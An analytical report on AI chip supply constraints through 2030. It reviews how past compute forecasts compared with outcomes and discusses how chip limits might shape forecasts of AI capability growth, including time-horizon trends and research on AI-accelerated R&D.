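These cases suggest that a developer's ability to pay matters more than when it booked capacity. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that between January and August, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion a year. With that income they can outbid most other users of AI chips, including some that booked earlier. If safety concerns or regulation kept them from releasing their best models, as Patel thinks possible, they would earn less per chip and lose some of this advantage.

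The companies that own the chips may be harder to displace. Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute while developing rival models, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could restrict its access or raise the price. Contracts limit that risk while they last, but when one ends, or Anthropic wants more compute than it covers, a cloud company with too few chips has to choose between selling compute to Anthropic and using it for its own models.

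New companies are less likely to get more compute the way Anthropic did. Chiam and colleagues found that even small clusters were already hard to rent in March. When Wei told analysts in July that there were "a lot of new players in the AI industry", he was talking about TSMC's customers, who mostly design chips. Anthropic was already among the five developers with the most compute when it sought more, and lenders would accept its promise to pay. A start-up with the same need in 2027 would not have the revenue to outbid Anthropic or a company like Broadcom to guarantee its debts.

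## What have forecasters assumed about chip supply, and how has it held up?

Several public forecasts of chip supply were available by early 2025. The forecasters were right that packaging and memory were short, but wrong to expect plenty of wafers until at least 2028. Most also underestimated how fast the supply of AI chips would grow. Both errors seem to have happened because AI companies bought more chips than the forecasters expected. The extra demand led suppliers to expand faster, but it also used up the spare wafers sooner.

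The chip supply figures used to check forecasts are themselves estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* says its sales figures draw on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. For example, Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates 422,000 units for Nvidia's H100 and H200 in the last quarter of 2023, with a range of 356,000 to 501,000. A forecast that differs from such an estimate by 10 or 15% may still have been right.

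### Epoch AI's 2024 study

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from 2024, examined whether the compute in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. To get there, it estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, FLOP (80% range) |
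|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in passing signals between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study expected power to bind first and chip manufacturing second. Its chip estimate rested on these assumptions:

- Factories make 100,000–330,000 leading-edge wafers a month at the start and 5–20% more each year, for a total of 10–37 million by 2030.
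- About 20% of those wafers go to data-centre GPUs.
- GPU production grows 30–100% a year, in line with packaging and HBM.
- The developer with the most chips owns 10–40% of the world's stock and uses about 80% of its own for training.

The study estimated that a single training run could use 100 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Its central assumption was that one run could use 26% of the world's chips, so 100 million implies a world stock of nearly 400 million.

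Supply has grown faster than these rates so far. Wafer use for accelerators rose about 120% in 2025, above the top of the range for GPU production. World output of N3 and N5 wafers rose about 50%, compared with a maximum of 20% in the study. Some of the increase in N3 and N5 output probably came from lines that had been partly idle after the 2023 downturn. Even so, factories made about 6.3 million of these wafers in 2024 and 2025 combined. At their late-2025 rate, the total will pass 10 million, the bottom of the study's range for 2030, by the end of 2026.

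The study's projection was too low even for 2024, the year it was published. The study cited expected shipments of 1.5–2 million H100s, while Epoch AI's later data add up to about 2.7 million H100s and H200s.

Epoch AI's forecast of wafer growth was low mainly because it was based on the past growth of TSMC's total capacity, which was a poor guide to the leading edge. Total capacity grew 8% a year from 2014 to 2023, while capital spending grew 15%. Epoch AI calculated that capacity might grow 27% a year if spending grew 50%, but it settled on 5–20% for the leading edge. The 8% rate is close to what JPMorgan expects for TSMC's total capacity in 2027 and 2028.

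The study also considered a scenario in which AI chips dominate TSMC's leading-edge lines, calling it plausible but leaving it out of the main estimate. If every wafer at 5 nanometres and below had gone to GPUs, the largest possible training run would have been four to ten times bigger. By 2026 AI had moved partway towards that scenario, using roughly 30% of combined N3 and N5 output and most of N3 output.

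It is too early to say whether the study was wrong about which constraint binds first. Chips are scarcer than power for the largest buyers in 2026, but the study was about 2030, and power could become the tighter limit before then. The study's implied stock of nearly 400 million H100e still looks reasonable, since it falls between the low and central cases for the end of 2029 (289 million and 492 million). Supply grew faster than expected at first, but slower growth later will probably offset this.

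### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research within three years. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how much hardware the scenario's companies would have. He expected the world's AI compute to grow 2.25 times a year and reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027.

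Dean got this rate by multiplying two others. He expected chip production, measured by area, to grow by a factor of 1.65 a year, and computing power per unit of area by a factor of 1.35. For production, he started from TSMC's plan to expand packaging capacity by a factor of 1.6 a year. He thought TSMC would beat the plan and double its capacity each year, but he divided that growth factor by 1.2 because newer packages are harder to make. He made the same adjustment for HBM.

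| Million H100e | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New compute in 2024 | 5 | 5 |
| New compute in 2025 | 11 | 13 |
| New compute in 2026 | 25 | 33, if it grows 2.5 times |
| New compute in 2027 | 60 | 69 (central case) |
| Stock at end of 2025 | 18 | 20 |
| Stock at end of 2026 | 40 | 53, on the same assumption |
| Stock at end of 2027 | 100 | 122 (central case) |

Dean's totals have held up well, though they are somewhat low. Epoch AI put cumulative sales at about 16 million H100e by the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a November 2026 estimate that capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. If that year ended in the third quarter of 2026, the stock had by then reached about 42 million H100e, already slightly above Dean's forecast for the end of 2026.

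Most of the error in Dean's forecast for 2025 came from underestimating chip production. His table has chip area growing by a factor of 1.64 that year, while the number of wafers used for accelerators grew by a factor of 2.2. His first guess, that production would double, was closer than the figure he reached after allowing for harder manufacturing. His forecast for computing power per unit of area was close: he expected it to grow by a factor of 1.36, and computing power per wafer grew by a factor of 1.25–1.35.

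He was less accurate about wafers, which he thought "very unlikely" to limit chip production before 2028. Accelerators had used at most 3% of TSMC's N3 and N5 output in 2023, and some of those lines had reportedly run at only 70% of capacity. He calculated that AI chip production would need no more than about 40% of the lines by 2027, even if it doubled every year.

AI's share of these wafers has risen roughly as it would have if production had doubled each year, to about 7% in 2024, 10% in 2025 and perhaps 30% in 2026, though the last figure includes CPUs and network chips. Yet wafers were already scarce in 2026. Dean had treated N3 and N5 as one pool with plenty of spare capacity, but the new accelerators all needed N3 at about the same time. He also assumed that AI could use wafers that were going to phone makers. Those customers had their own designs and orders, so the lines could be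 full long before AI's share came near 100%.

Dean expected wafer supply to slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25 times a year after 2027. That is close to the central case for 2029, in which AI's share of wafers has stopped rising and its wafer supply grows 1.3 times. If computing power per unit of area kept growing 1.35 times a year, Dean's 60 million H100e of new compute in 2027 would become about 170 million in 2029, between the low and central cases. He seems to have predicted the slowdown in wafer supply correctly but expected wafers to become scarce later than they did.

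Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects AI compute to 2031 by world region, draws heavily on his model, so any agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

### Do bigger projects have to grow more slowly?

In 2025 Epoch AI published two pieces that differ on whether growth will last. *AI in 2030* argued that compute, investment, hardware and energy would probably keep growing exponentially to 2030, though it named chip supply as one of several things that could interrupt this growth. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted a slowdown. The first was mainly about whether growth is feasible, and the second about how investors would behave.

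The case for a slowdown starts from the cost of being wrong. Nobody knows how much money a much larger model will earn, so investors prefer to scale up in steps and look at the returns before paying for the next one. Each step also takes longer than the last, because it needs slower kinds of construction:

| What the developer needs | Its total investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
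| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On these figures, lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2 times a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay the cluster until about 2035.

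Delays can add up to five years if each step of growth has to wait for the one before. Going from $15 billion to nearly $1 trillion takes six doublings, or less than two tenfold increases. If each doubling takes about 0.3 years longer than the previous one, that adds between four and a half and just over six years. If developers grew in tenfold steps instead, the delay would be only one to three years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how often investors stop to check their returns, which nobody has measured.

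The article gives some reasons for doubt. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, though such projects normally take one to two years. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money. The article also suggests that lead times might grow by only four months for each tenfold increase.

The largest developers have not slowed down so far. OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, which is faster than the 2.2 times a year the forecast was based on. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (3.3 times a year). If larger sites took much longer to build, that rate would probably have fallen.

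Developers have avoided some of the delay by using infrastructure that other companies had already built. Anthropic, for instance, rented Colossus 1 instead of waiting for a new building or new chips. It has also signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of compute before it could know how well the resulting models would sell. Both examples contradict the view that investors wait for results before each step.

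The argument fits TSMC better. TSMC held its capital spending at about $30 billion through 2024, waited for convincing evidence of demand, and then needed years to build. The table's lead times for fabs are also close to TSMC's own figure of three to five years. But new fabs became necessary earlier than in the table, which counts the investment of one developer at a time. TSMC has to supply all of them, and the large data-centre operators together are spending about $725 billion on AI in 2026. The predicted slowdown may therefore come from the shared chip supply, after the largest developers have run out of existing capacity to rent or buy.

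### TSMC's forecast of its own AI revenue

In 2023, TSMC expected demand for AI server chips to grow about 50% a year for five years. In January 2025, it forecast that AI accelerator revenue would grow at a mid-40s percentage rate each year from 2024 to 2029. It raised that rate to the mid-to-high 50s in January 2026, and in July Wei called the outlook stronger still. Revenue would grow 6.4-fold by 2029 at 45% a year and 9.5-fold at 57%, so the January 2026 revision raised the implied 2029 revenue by about half.

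TSMC has raised its forecast for the whole chip market by a similar amount. It now expects the market to exceed $1.5 trillion by 2030, up from $1 trillion, according to TrendForce.

Revenue growth overstates the growth in wafers if TSMC earns more from each wafer. N3 wafers cost more than N5 wafers, TSMC can raise its prices, and customers may buy more packaging with each wafer. The relation is:

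growth factor of wafers = growth factor of revenue ÷ growth factor of revenue per wafer

The table applies this to revenue growth of 57% a year. TSMC doesn't publish its revenue per AI wafer, so the first column lists possible values. The last column assumes that computing power per wafer grows by a factor of 1.35 each year.

| Revenue per AI wafer | AI wafers | AI wafers in 2029 compared with 2024 | Compute flow |
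|---|---|---|---|
| No change | +57% a year | 9.5 times | 2.1 times a year |
| +5% a year | +50% a year | 7.5 times | 2.0 times a year |
| +10% a year | +43% a year | 5.9 times | 1.9 times a year |
| +20% a year | +31% a year | 3.8 times | 1.8 times a year |

The number of wafers depends heavily on the price assumed, but compute flow grows about twofold a year in every row. That is close to the central case but slower than the 2.7-fold growth of 2025. TSMC's January guidance therefore implies slower growth in AI compute, even though it forecasts rapidly rising sales.

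Across the industry, chip revenue does not closely track production volume. Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* had revenue on course to rise 22% in 2025, while shipments of silicon wafers rose only 5.4%. Deloitte also expected generative AI chips to bring in about half of all chip revenue in 2026 from fewer than 20 million chips, or about 0.002% of the roughly one trillion sold each year. Deloitte gives that share as 0.2%, which seems to be an error.

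In 2024, Epoch AI allowed for price rises when it converted a forecast of 50% growth in demand at TSMC into about 35% growth in GPU volume. It assumed that price rises would add five percentage points a year to TSMC's operating margin. Its published shortcut, which subtracts the five points from 50%, would give 45%, but a fuller calculation supports a figure close to 35%. If price rises alone lifted the margin from 42% to 47%, prices would go up 9% and volume about 37%. The method was sound, but the demand forecast turned out to be too low.

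TSMC's guidance is also partly a plan, because while TSMC is sold out, its AI revenue depends on how much capacity it builds, which customers get it and what they pay. TSMC controls much of that, so it is unlikely to miss its guidance by a wide margin unless demand collapses. For the same reason, the guidance is weak evidence of how much TSMC could supply if it invested more.

### Forecasts from 2026

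By 2026 most analysts agreed that chips were short, but they disagreed about which inputs limited supply. SemiAnalysis expected N3 wafers to be the main limit. In April, the market research firm IDC (2026) called HBM the primary constraint and expected no meaningful new supply before late 2026. In early May, TrendForce named both 3–2 nanometre wafers and advanced packaging, according to SemiMedia's *AI demand keeps 3nm and CoWoS capacity tight through 2027* (2026), and said the shortage had spread to packaging equipment and materials. These firms presumably know the same suppliers and customers, so their disagreement suggests that the inputs were similarly scarce.

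Forecasts of packaging growth also vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry enters giga cycle as AI infrastructure spending reshapes demand* cites a projection that CoWoS capacity will grow more than 60% in 2026, while the benchmarks that Epoch AI collected imply about 40%. An analyst in I-Connect007's *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore's Law Slows* expects packaging for AI data-centre chips to grow 45.5% a year from 2024 to 2030. That seems to be a forecast of market value, so it may reflect higher prices as well as more packages.

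In May, Epoch AI instead based its estimate on spending. The largest cloud companies were raising their capital spending about 70% a year, and AI chips had historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying the two gives growth of 2.2 times a year, and Epoch AI allowed a range of two to three. Growth in the latest year was 2.6 times, near the middle of that range.

This method works only if factories can turn extra money into extra chips. That was a fair assumption in 2025, when factories still had spare logic wafers, but it becomes weaker as AI takes most of N3. Buyers who compete for a fixed number of wafers mainly raise the price. GPU rental prices had already risen about 30% in 2026 when Epoch AI made its forecast. A supply-based forecast, such as JPMorgan's count of new wafer capacity, is probably a better guide to 2027 and 2028.

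### Why most of the forecasts were too low

The table puts the clearest misses together.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome or latest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers (Epoch AI, 2024) | +5–20% a year | About +50% in 2025 |
| AI chip production (Epoch AI, 2024) | +30–100% a year | About +120% in 2025, in wafers |
| AI chip production (Dean, 2025) | +65% a year | About +120% in 2025, in wafers |
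| CoWoS capacity (TSMC's plan, as of 2024) | +60% a year to 2026 | More than doubled each year to 2025; about +40% in 2026 |
| EUV machines made in 2030 (Patel, 2026) | Just over 100 | ASML is considering 110 for 2028 |
| Wafers limit AI chips (Dean, 2025) | After 2027 | 2026 |
| Growth of world compute (Epoch AI's trend, January 2026) | 3.3 times a year | 2.6 times in the latest year |

Some of these errors came from extrapolating past expansion. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC expanded to meet demand from phones and PCs, so its growth in those years was a poor guide to what it would build once AI companies wanted far more chips. Extrapolation can also make forecasts too high. The 3.3-fold trend in world compute included the surge of 2023, and extending it from January 2026 gives about a quarter more compute in January 2027 than the latest growth rate implies.

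Other forecasters treated announced plans as fixed. Suppliers usually announce what they are confident of selling, and they announce more when demand rises. I-Connect007's *SEMI Forecasts 69% Growth in Advanced Chipmaking Capacity Through 2028* reports a 2025 forecast by SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's trade association, that advanced capacity would grow 69% from 2024 to 2028, or about 14% a year. SEMI expected the whole industry to spend just over $50 billion on equipment for advanced processes in 2028. TSMC alone is already spending $42–51 billion on advanced processes in 2026, though that includes buildings.

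HBM forecasts have changed in the same way. The projection in Tom's Hardware's article was for HBM revenue to rise from $16 billion in 2024 to more than $100 billion by 2030. In December 2025, Micron said the market would reach $100 billion in 2028, two years earlier than it had previously expected. HBM prices may account for part of the change.

Forecasts that let supply respond to demand have done better, at least since 2024. Dean assumed that packaging and memory makers would beat their plans, and Epoch AI worked from spending. But packaging supply responds much faster than wafer supply, so a model that lets packaging, memory and wafers respond equally fast would have done well in 2025 but would probably be too optimistic about 2027.

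### Should today's forecasts be higher?

Most past forecasts were too low, which may be a reason to raise current ones, and Dean's record can be used to estimate by how much. His figure for new compute matched the outcome in 2024, was about 15% too low in 2025 and will be about 25% too low in 2026 if compute flow grows 2.5 times. On these figures, growth is about 15% a year faster than he expected. Applying the same correction to the central case would raise compute flow in 2029 from 235 million H100e to nearly 360 million.

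That correction is probably too large. Much of the surprise in 2025 came from gains that can't be repeated to the same extent. AI companies raised their share of leading-edge wafers by a factor of 1.4 in one year, TSMC filled lines that had been partly idle, and packaging was growing from a small base. By 2027 AI is due to take 86% of N3, and TSMC is already running its lines at full capacity.

The central case also starts from plans that TSMC enlarged several times during 2026, so it already includes some of the correction. TSMC has little time to add more capacity for 2027 and 2028, since a fab it hasn't started will contribute almost nothing by then.

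The seven errors are also not fully independent, since nearly all of them come from one AI boom that most people underestimated. They are therefore weak evidence that the next forecast will also be too low. In late 2021, during the previous shortage, a forecaster could have pointed to two years of rising chip demand and revised every capacity plan upwards, about a year before TSMC cut back.

The case for raising the forecasts is stronger for 2029 and 2030, because TSMC has not yet set most of the budgets that will determine its output in those years. If leading-edge wafer output grew by a factor of 1.5 in 2029 instead of 1.3, compute flow would be about 270 million H100e instead of 235 million, provided that packaging and memory kept up. A slump in AI spending in 2027 or 2028 would reduce the same budgets, so the range for 2029 and 2030 should be wider in both directions.

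## How should a chip-supply limit enter a forecast of AI capabilities?

To get from an estimate of future compute to a forecast of AI capabilities, a forecaster has to decide how rigid the supply limit is in each year and how much AI progress depends on getting more compute.

### A cap, a minimum or a curve

The simplest way to represent supply is a fixed cap on the number of accelerators that AI companies can get in a given year. This is nearly right for 2027, because TSMC can't build a new fab in time. Even new equipment for an existing fab takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, not counting installation, according to Epoch AI. A fixed cap is a poor choice for 2029 or 2030, because suppliers have time to expand, as TSMC did with CoWoS packaging.

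Since an accelerator needs logic, memory and packaging, a better model estimates each limit separately and takes the lowest. Suppose wafers, packaging and memory will each be enough for either 8 million or 12 million accelerators, with equal probability. Each limit averages 10 million, so it is tempting to forecast 10 million accelerators. But output reaches 12 million only if all three limits turn out high. If they are independent, that happens one time in eight, and the average output is:

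(1/8 × 12) + (7/8 × 8) = 8.5 million

The same holds for other numbers. Output can't exceed any of the limits, so its average can't exceed the lowest of their averages. Average output falls below that whenever an input other than the one with the lowest average limit is sometimes the scarcest.

How far average output falls depends on whether the limits move together. If a single cause set all three limits in the example, they would all be high half the time and all be low the other half, and average output would be 10 million. The real limits do share causes. Large orders from AI companies encourage TSMC, packaging firms and memory makers to expand, and a slump would make all of them cut back. A model that draws the limits independently will therefore tend to put average output too low. It will also understate the chance of a very good year, which in the example is one in eight if the limits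 are independent but one in two if they move together.

Competition for the same equipment has the opposite effect. If ASML can make only a limited number of EUV machines, each one that goes to a memory maker leaves one fewer for logic. In the example, if the two limits always moved in opposite directions, one would always be low and output would stay at 8 million.

With realistic ranges, accounting for uncertainty in every limit can halve the estimated size of the largest possible training run. In Epoch AI's 2024 study, power was the tightest of the four limits on training runs, with a midpoint of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If the four limits are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median of the lowest one is about 10²⁹ FLOP. If they are perfectly correlated, the median stays at 2 × 10²⁹. The true median is probably between these two values.

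Demand belongs in the minimum too, since factories won't make chips that nobody orders. But a minimum still treats each limit as something that happens to suppliers, when they can respond to higher prices and larger orders. A supply curve allows for this:

output = planned output × (spending ÷ expected spending)^e

The exponent e measures how strongly output responds. The table shows a hypothetical case, with invented values for e, in which AI companies committed in late 2026 to spend twice as much each year as suppliers had expected.

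| Year | e | Extra chips | Rise in price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.1 | 7% | 87% |
| 2028 | 0.3 | 23% | 62% |
| 2029 | 0.7 | 62% | 23% |

Higher prices can raise chip output only a little in 2027 but much more in 2029. The date of the commitment matters as much as the date of delivery, because by early 2028 it will be too late to start a fab that could add to 2029 output. A forecast that assumes a surge of AI spending in 2028 therefore shouldn't give it much effect on chip output before 2030.

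*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, limits compute growth through adjustment costs, which make it expensive to add compute quickly. Costs alone may not limit growth enough. According to Epoch AI, GATE's results imply that investing $25 trillion in AI immediately would be optimal, a figure Epoch AI itself calls dubious. It points out that the model doesn't explicitly include steps that must happen in sequence, such as building a fab before installing its tools.

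### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

Many forecasters measure capability by time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives models tasks that people have also done and measures each task's length by how long people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

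The doubling time of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it had, the doubling time could change too.

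Equal proportional increases in time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI, while longer ones get steadily harder. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some past growth may have come from crossing this easier range. If so, a forecast based on the whole record since 2019 would overestimate how much a given increase in compute raises the horizon.

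In May 2026 METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. It added much longer tasks in its November update, but its account of that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

Benchmarks may overstate what models can do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the tasks AI can handle inside these companies are far shorter, and that OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend would predict. So time-horizon forecasts mainly predict performance on well-defined tasks.

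### If progress is proportional to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a simple rule from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is the compute developers use for experiments, and A is the efficiency of their algorithms. If a better algorithm needs half as much compute for the same result, A doubles. F can be any smooth function that turns effective compute, A × C, into a time horizon. The equation for A comes from the economics of research. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much additional experiments help.

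The derivation has four steps:

- Dividing the equation for A by A shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate is steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. While compute is growing quickly, most of this adjustment takes months.
- The growth rate of Y equals ε times the combined growth rates of A and C. The elasticity ε is the percentage rise in time horizon from 1% more training compute, with algorithms held fixed.
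- If developers keep the same split between training and experiments, C and E both grow at the same rate, g, as total research compute.
- Substituting these results gives:

growth rate of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

Time horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2018–2019 to 2025, so ε must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon. These rates are logarithmic, so going from fourfold to twofold growth a year halves the rate, because compute doubles once a year instead of twice.

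Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and take λ/β to be 0.95, based on an earlier estimate for OpenAI. These values imply that doubling research compute multiplies the time horizon by about 1.85. Larger training runs alone would multiply it by 1.37, and the rest comes from algorithms that developers find by running more experiments.

The important assumption is that experiments, not researchers, limit how fast algorithms improve. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems do the research themselves and improve faster and faster on the same chips. The paper acknowledges this and limits its model to the period before such a process begins.

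They tested part of the theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, so time horizon should rise with compute in a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of results (30 data points in all), and 95% after they adjusted for models with an inefficient balance of size and training data.

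The fit is good, but it tests only the effect of training compute. Algorithms barely change within a family, so the experiment can't show whether they would improve more slowly if developers had less compute, which is the more controversial half of the model. The authors also inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. They measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

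### How long the delays could be

The delay forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. The model predicts that AI will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute had stayed on trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The slowdown delays more demanding milestones longer because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. A model that is already close to a one-week horizon may reach it while compute is still growing fast, but it must make most of the progress towards a one-month horizon, or towards higher reliability, at the slower rate.

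The results are sensitive to the shape of F. In the Llama and Qwen data, the benefit of extra compute seemed to shrink slightly at the top end. Allowing for this increased the estimated delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Data from two model families is weak evidence for choosing between those estimates.

Adding human researchers to the model makes much less difference. Halving the growth rate of compute then lowers the growth rate of time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% if the two were proportional. But this assumes that research staff grow 1.6 times a year, as OpenAI's had. If AI multiplied effective research labour tenfold each year, and compute had been growing fourfold a year before the slowdown, the same formula would give a fall of a little under 30%. Proportionality therefore becomes less accurate as AI does more of the research, unless experiments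 limit how fast that research can proceed.

### Can software improve without more chips?

Economists describe how well labour can replace compute with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is high, a company with plenty of researchers can manage with few chips. When σ is close to zero it needs both in fixed proportions, so more researchers add nothing if the number of chips stays the same. A common formula is:

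research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

If ρ is negative, even unlimited labour can raise output only so far. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a limit of about 30 times the present pace for ρ = −0.2. The equal weights in the formula above give almost the same result, and much lower limits when ρ is more negative:

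| ρ | σ | Largest speed-up with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 1 | Very large |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 times |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times |

A limit of 32 times would hardly matter for forecasts to 2030, but a limit of two would rule out most fast scenarios. The evidence so far doesn't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from data on AI companies' research compute and wages. In their baseline model, the two were strong substitutes. When they accounted for experiments having to grow with the largest models, σ was close to zero. They warn that the data are limited.

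The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much compute a useful experiment needs. If researchers can test an idea on a small model, more efficient software lets them run more tests on the same chips, which partly offsets the chip shortage. If many ideas work on small models but fail on large ones, a useful test may need a good part of the compute of a full training run. Developers make those runs about as large as they can, so they will always have enough compute for only a few such tests. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data and assumptions are too shaky to settle the question, and that experiments would be the best way to make progress.

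A lack of compute can limit more than AI researchers' experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute that runs AI researchers and the compute that trains their successors as separate possible bottlenecks. A company with a million AI researchers needs chips to run them, and it can't use those chips to serve customers at the same time.

Some models of fast progress leave out chip-supply limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, examines only when AI labour can replace human labour. It leaves shortages of training and experimental compute to later work, so its results can't show that a chip shortage wouldn't matter.

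### What happened at Anthropic

The best recent evidence comes from METR's eleven-week investigation of Anthropic. Its main finding, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though METR called that share very uncertain.

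If METR is right, progress at Anthropic has sped up for reasons other than larger training runs, which would be hard to explain if compute alone set the pace. But training runs aren't the only use of research compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more compute for experiments. In his formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace, but if compute stayed fixed, labour would have to rise about 3.5-fold to do the same. Once he allows for more research compute, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

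On METR's account, Anthropic might keep up much of its new pace with the same growth in compute, whereas on Tadepalli's it would need to keep expanding its experiments, and a chip shortage would slow it down. Tadepalli's formula still sets no ceiling, because more labour can always make up for missing compute, though each further loss of compute takes more labour to offset.

Outsiders can't check which account is closer to the truth. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR wasn't confident in this conclusion. TheZvi's newsletter article on recursive self-improvement, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential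 RSI in 2027*, points out that the material Anthropic removed included the analysis of bottlenecks.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extrapolates the trend on the assumption that faster research produces AI that speeds up research further. This naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The largest additions to chip capacity come later, so most of the progress in this scenario would have to come from better software and from chips that factories already plan to make.

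Poor judgement could also slow AI research. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models that are good at coding but bad at choosing what to test may use scarce compute on uninformative experiments.

### A one-month target under different assumptions

In this illustrative example, an AI system has a 16-hour time horizon, and the target is 167 hours, or about one working month. Reaching it requires a 10.4-fold increase, or about 3.4 doublings. The horizon has been doubling every four months while compute grew fourfold a year, so the target is 13.5 months away if both trends continue. The table shows how long it would take if compute grew more slowly from the start.

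| Yearly growth of compute | All progress depends on compute | Half depends on compute | None depends on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 13.5 months | 13.5 months | 13.5 months |
| 3 times | 17 months | 15 months | 13.5 months |
| 2 times | 27 months | 18 months | 13.5 months |
| 1.5 times | 46 months | 21 months | 13.5 months |

If AI progress is fully proportional to compute growth, slowing that growth from fourfold to twofold halves the pace of progress, from three doublings a year to one and a half. If half of progress is independent of compute, the pace falls by only a quarter.

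Whitfill and colleagues' estimates suggest a result near the middle column. With their values, fourfold growth in compute would double the time horizon about every 6.8 months, which is close to the seven months METR observed up to 2025 but doesn't explain a four-month doubling time. If the extra progress comes from something that doesn't need more compute, a fall to twofold compute growth would put the target about 19 months away. But some of the recent speed-up may have come from developers quickly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, which they couldn't repeat with few additional chips.

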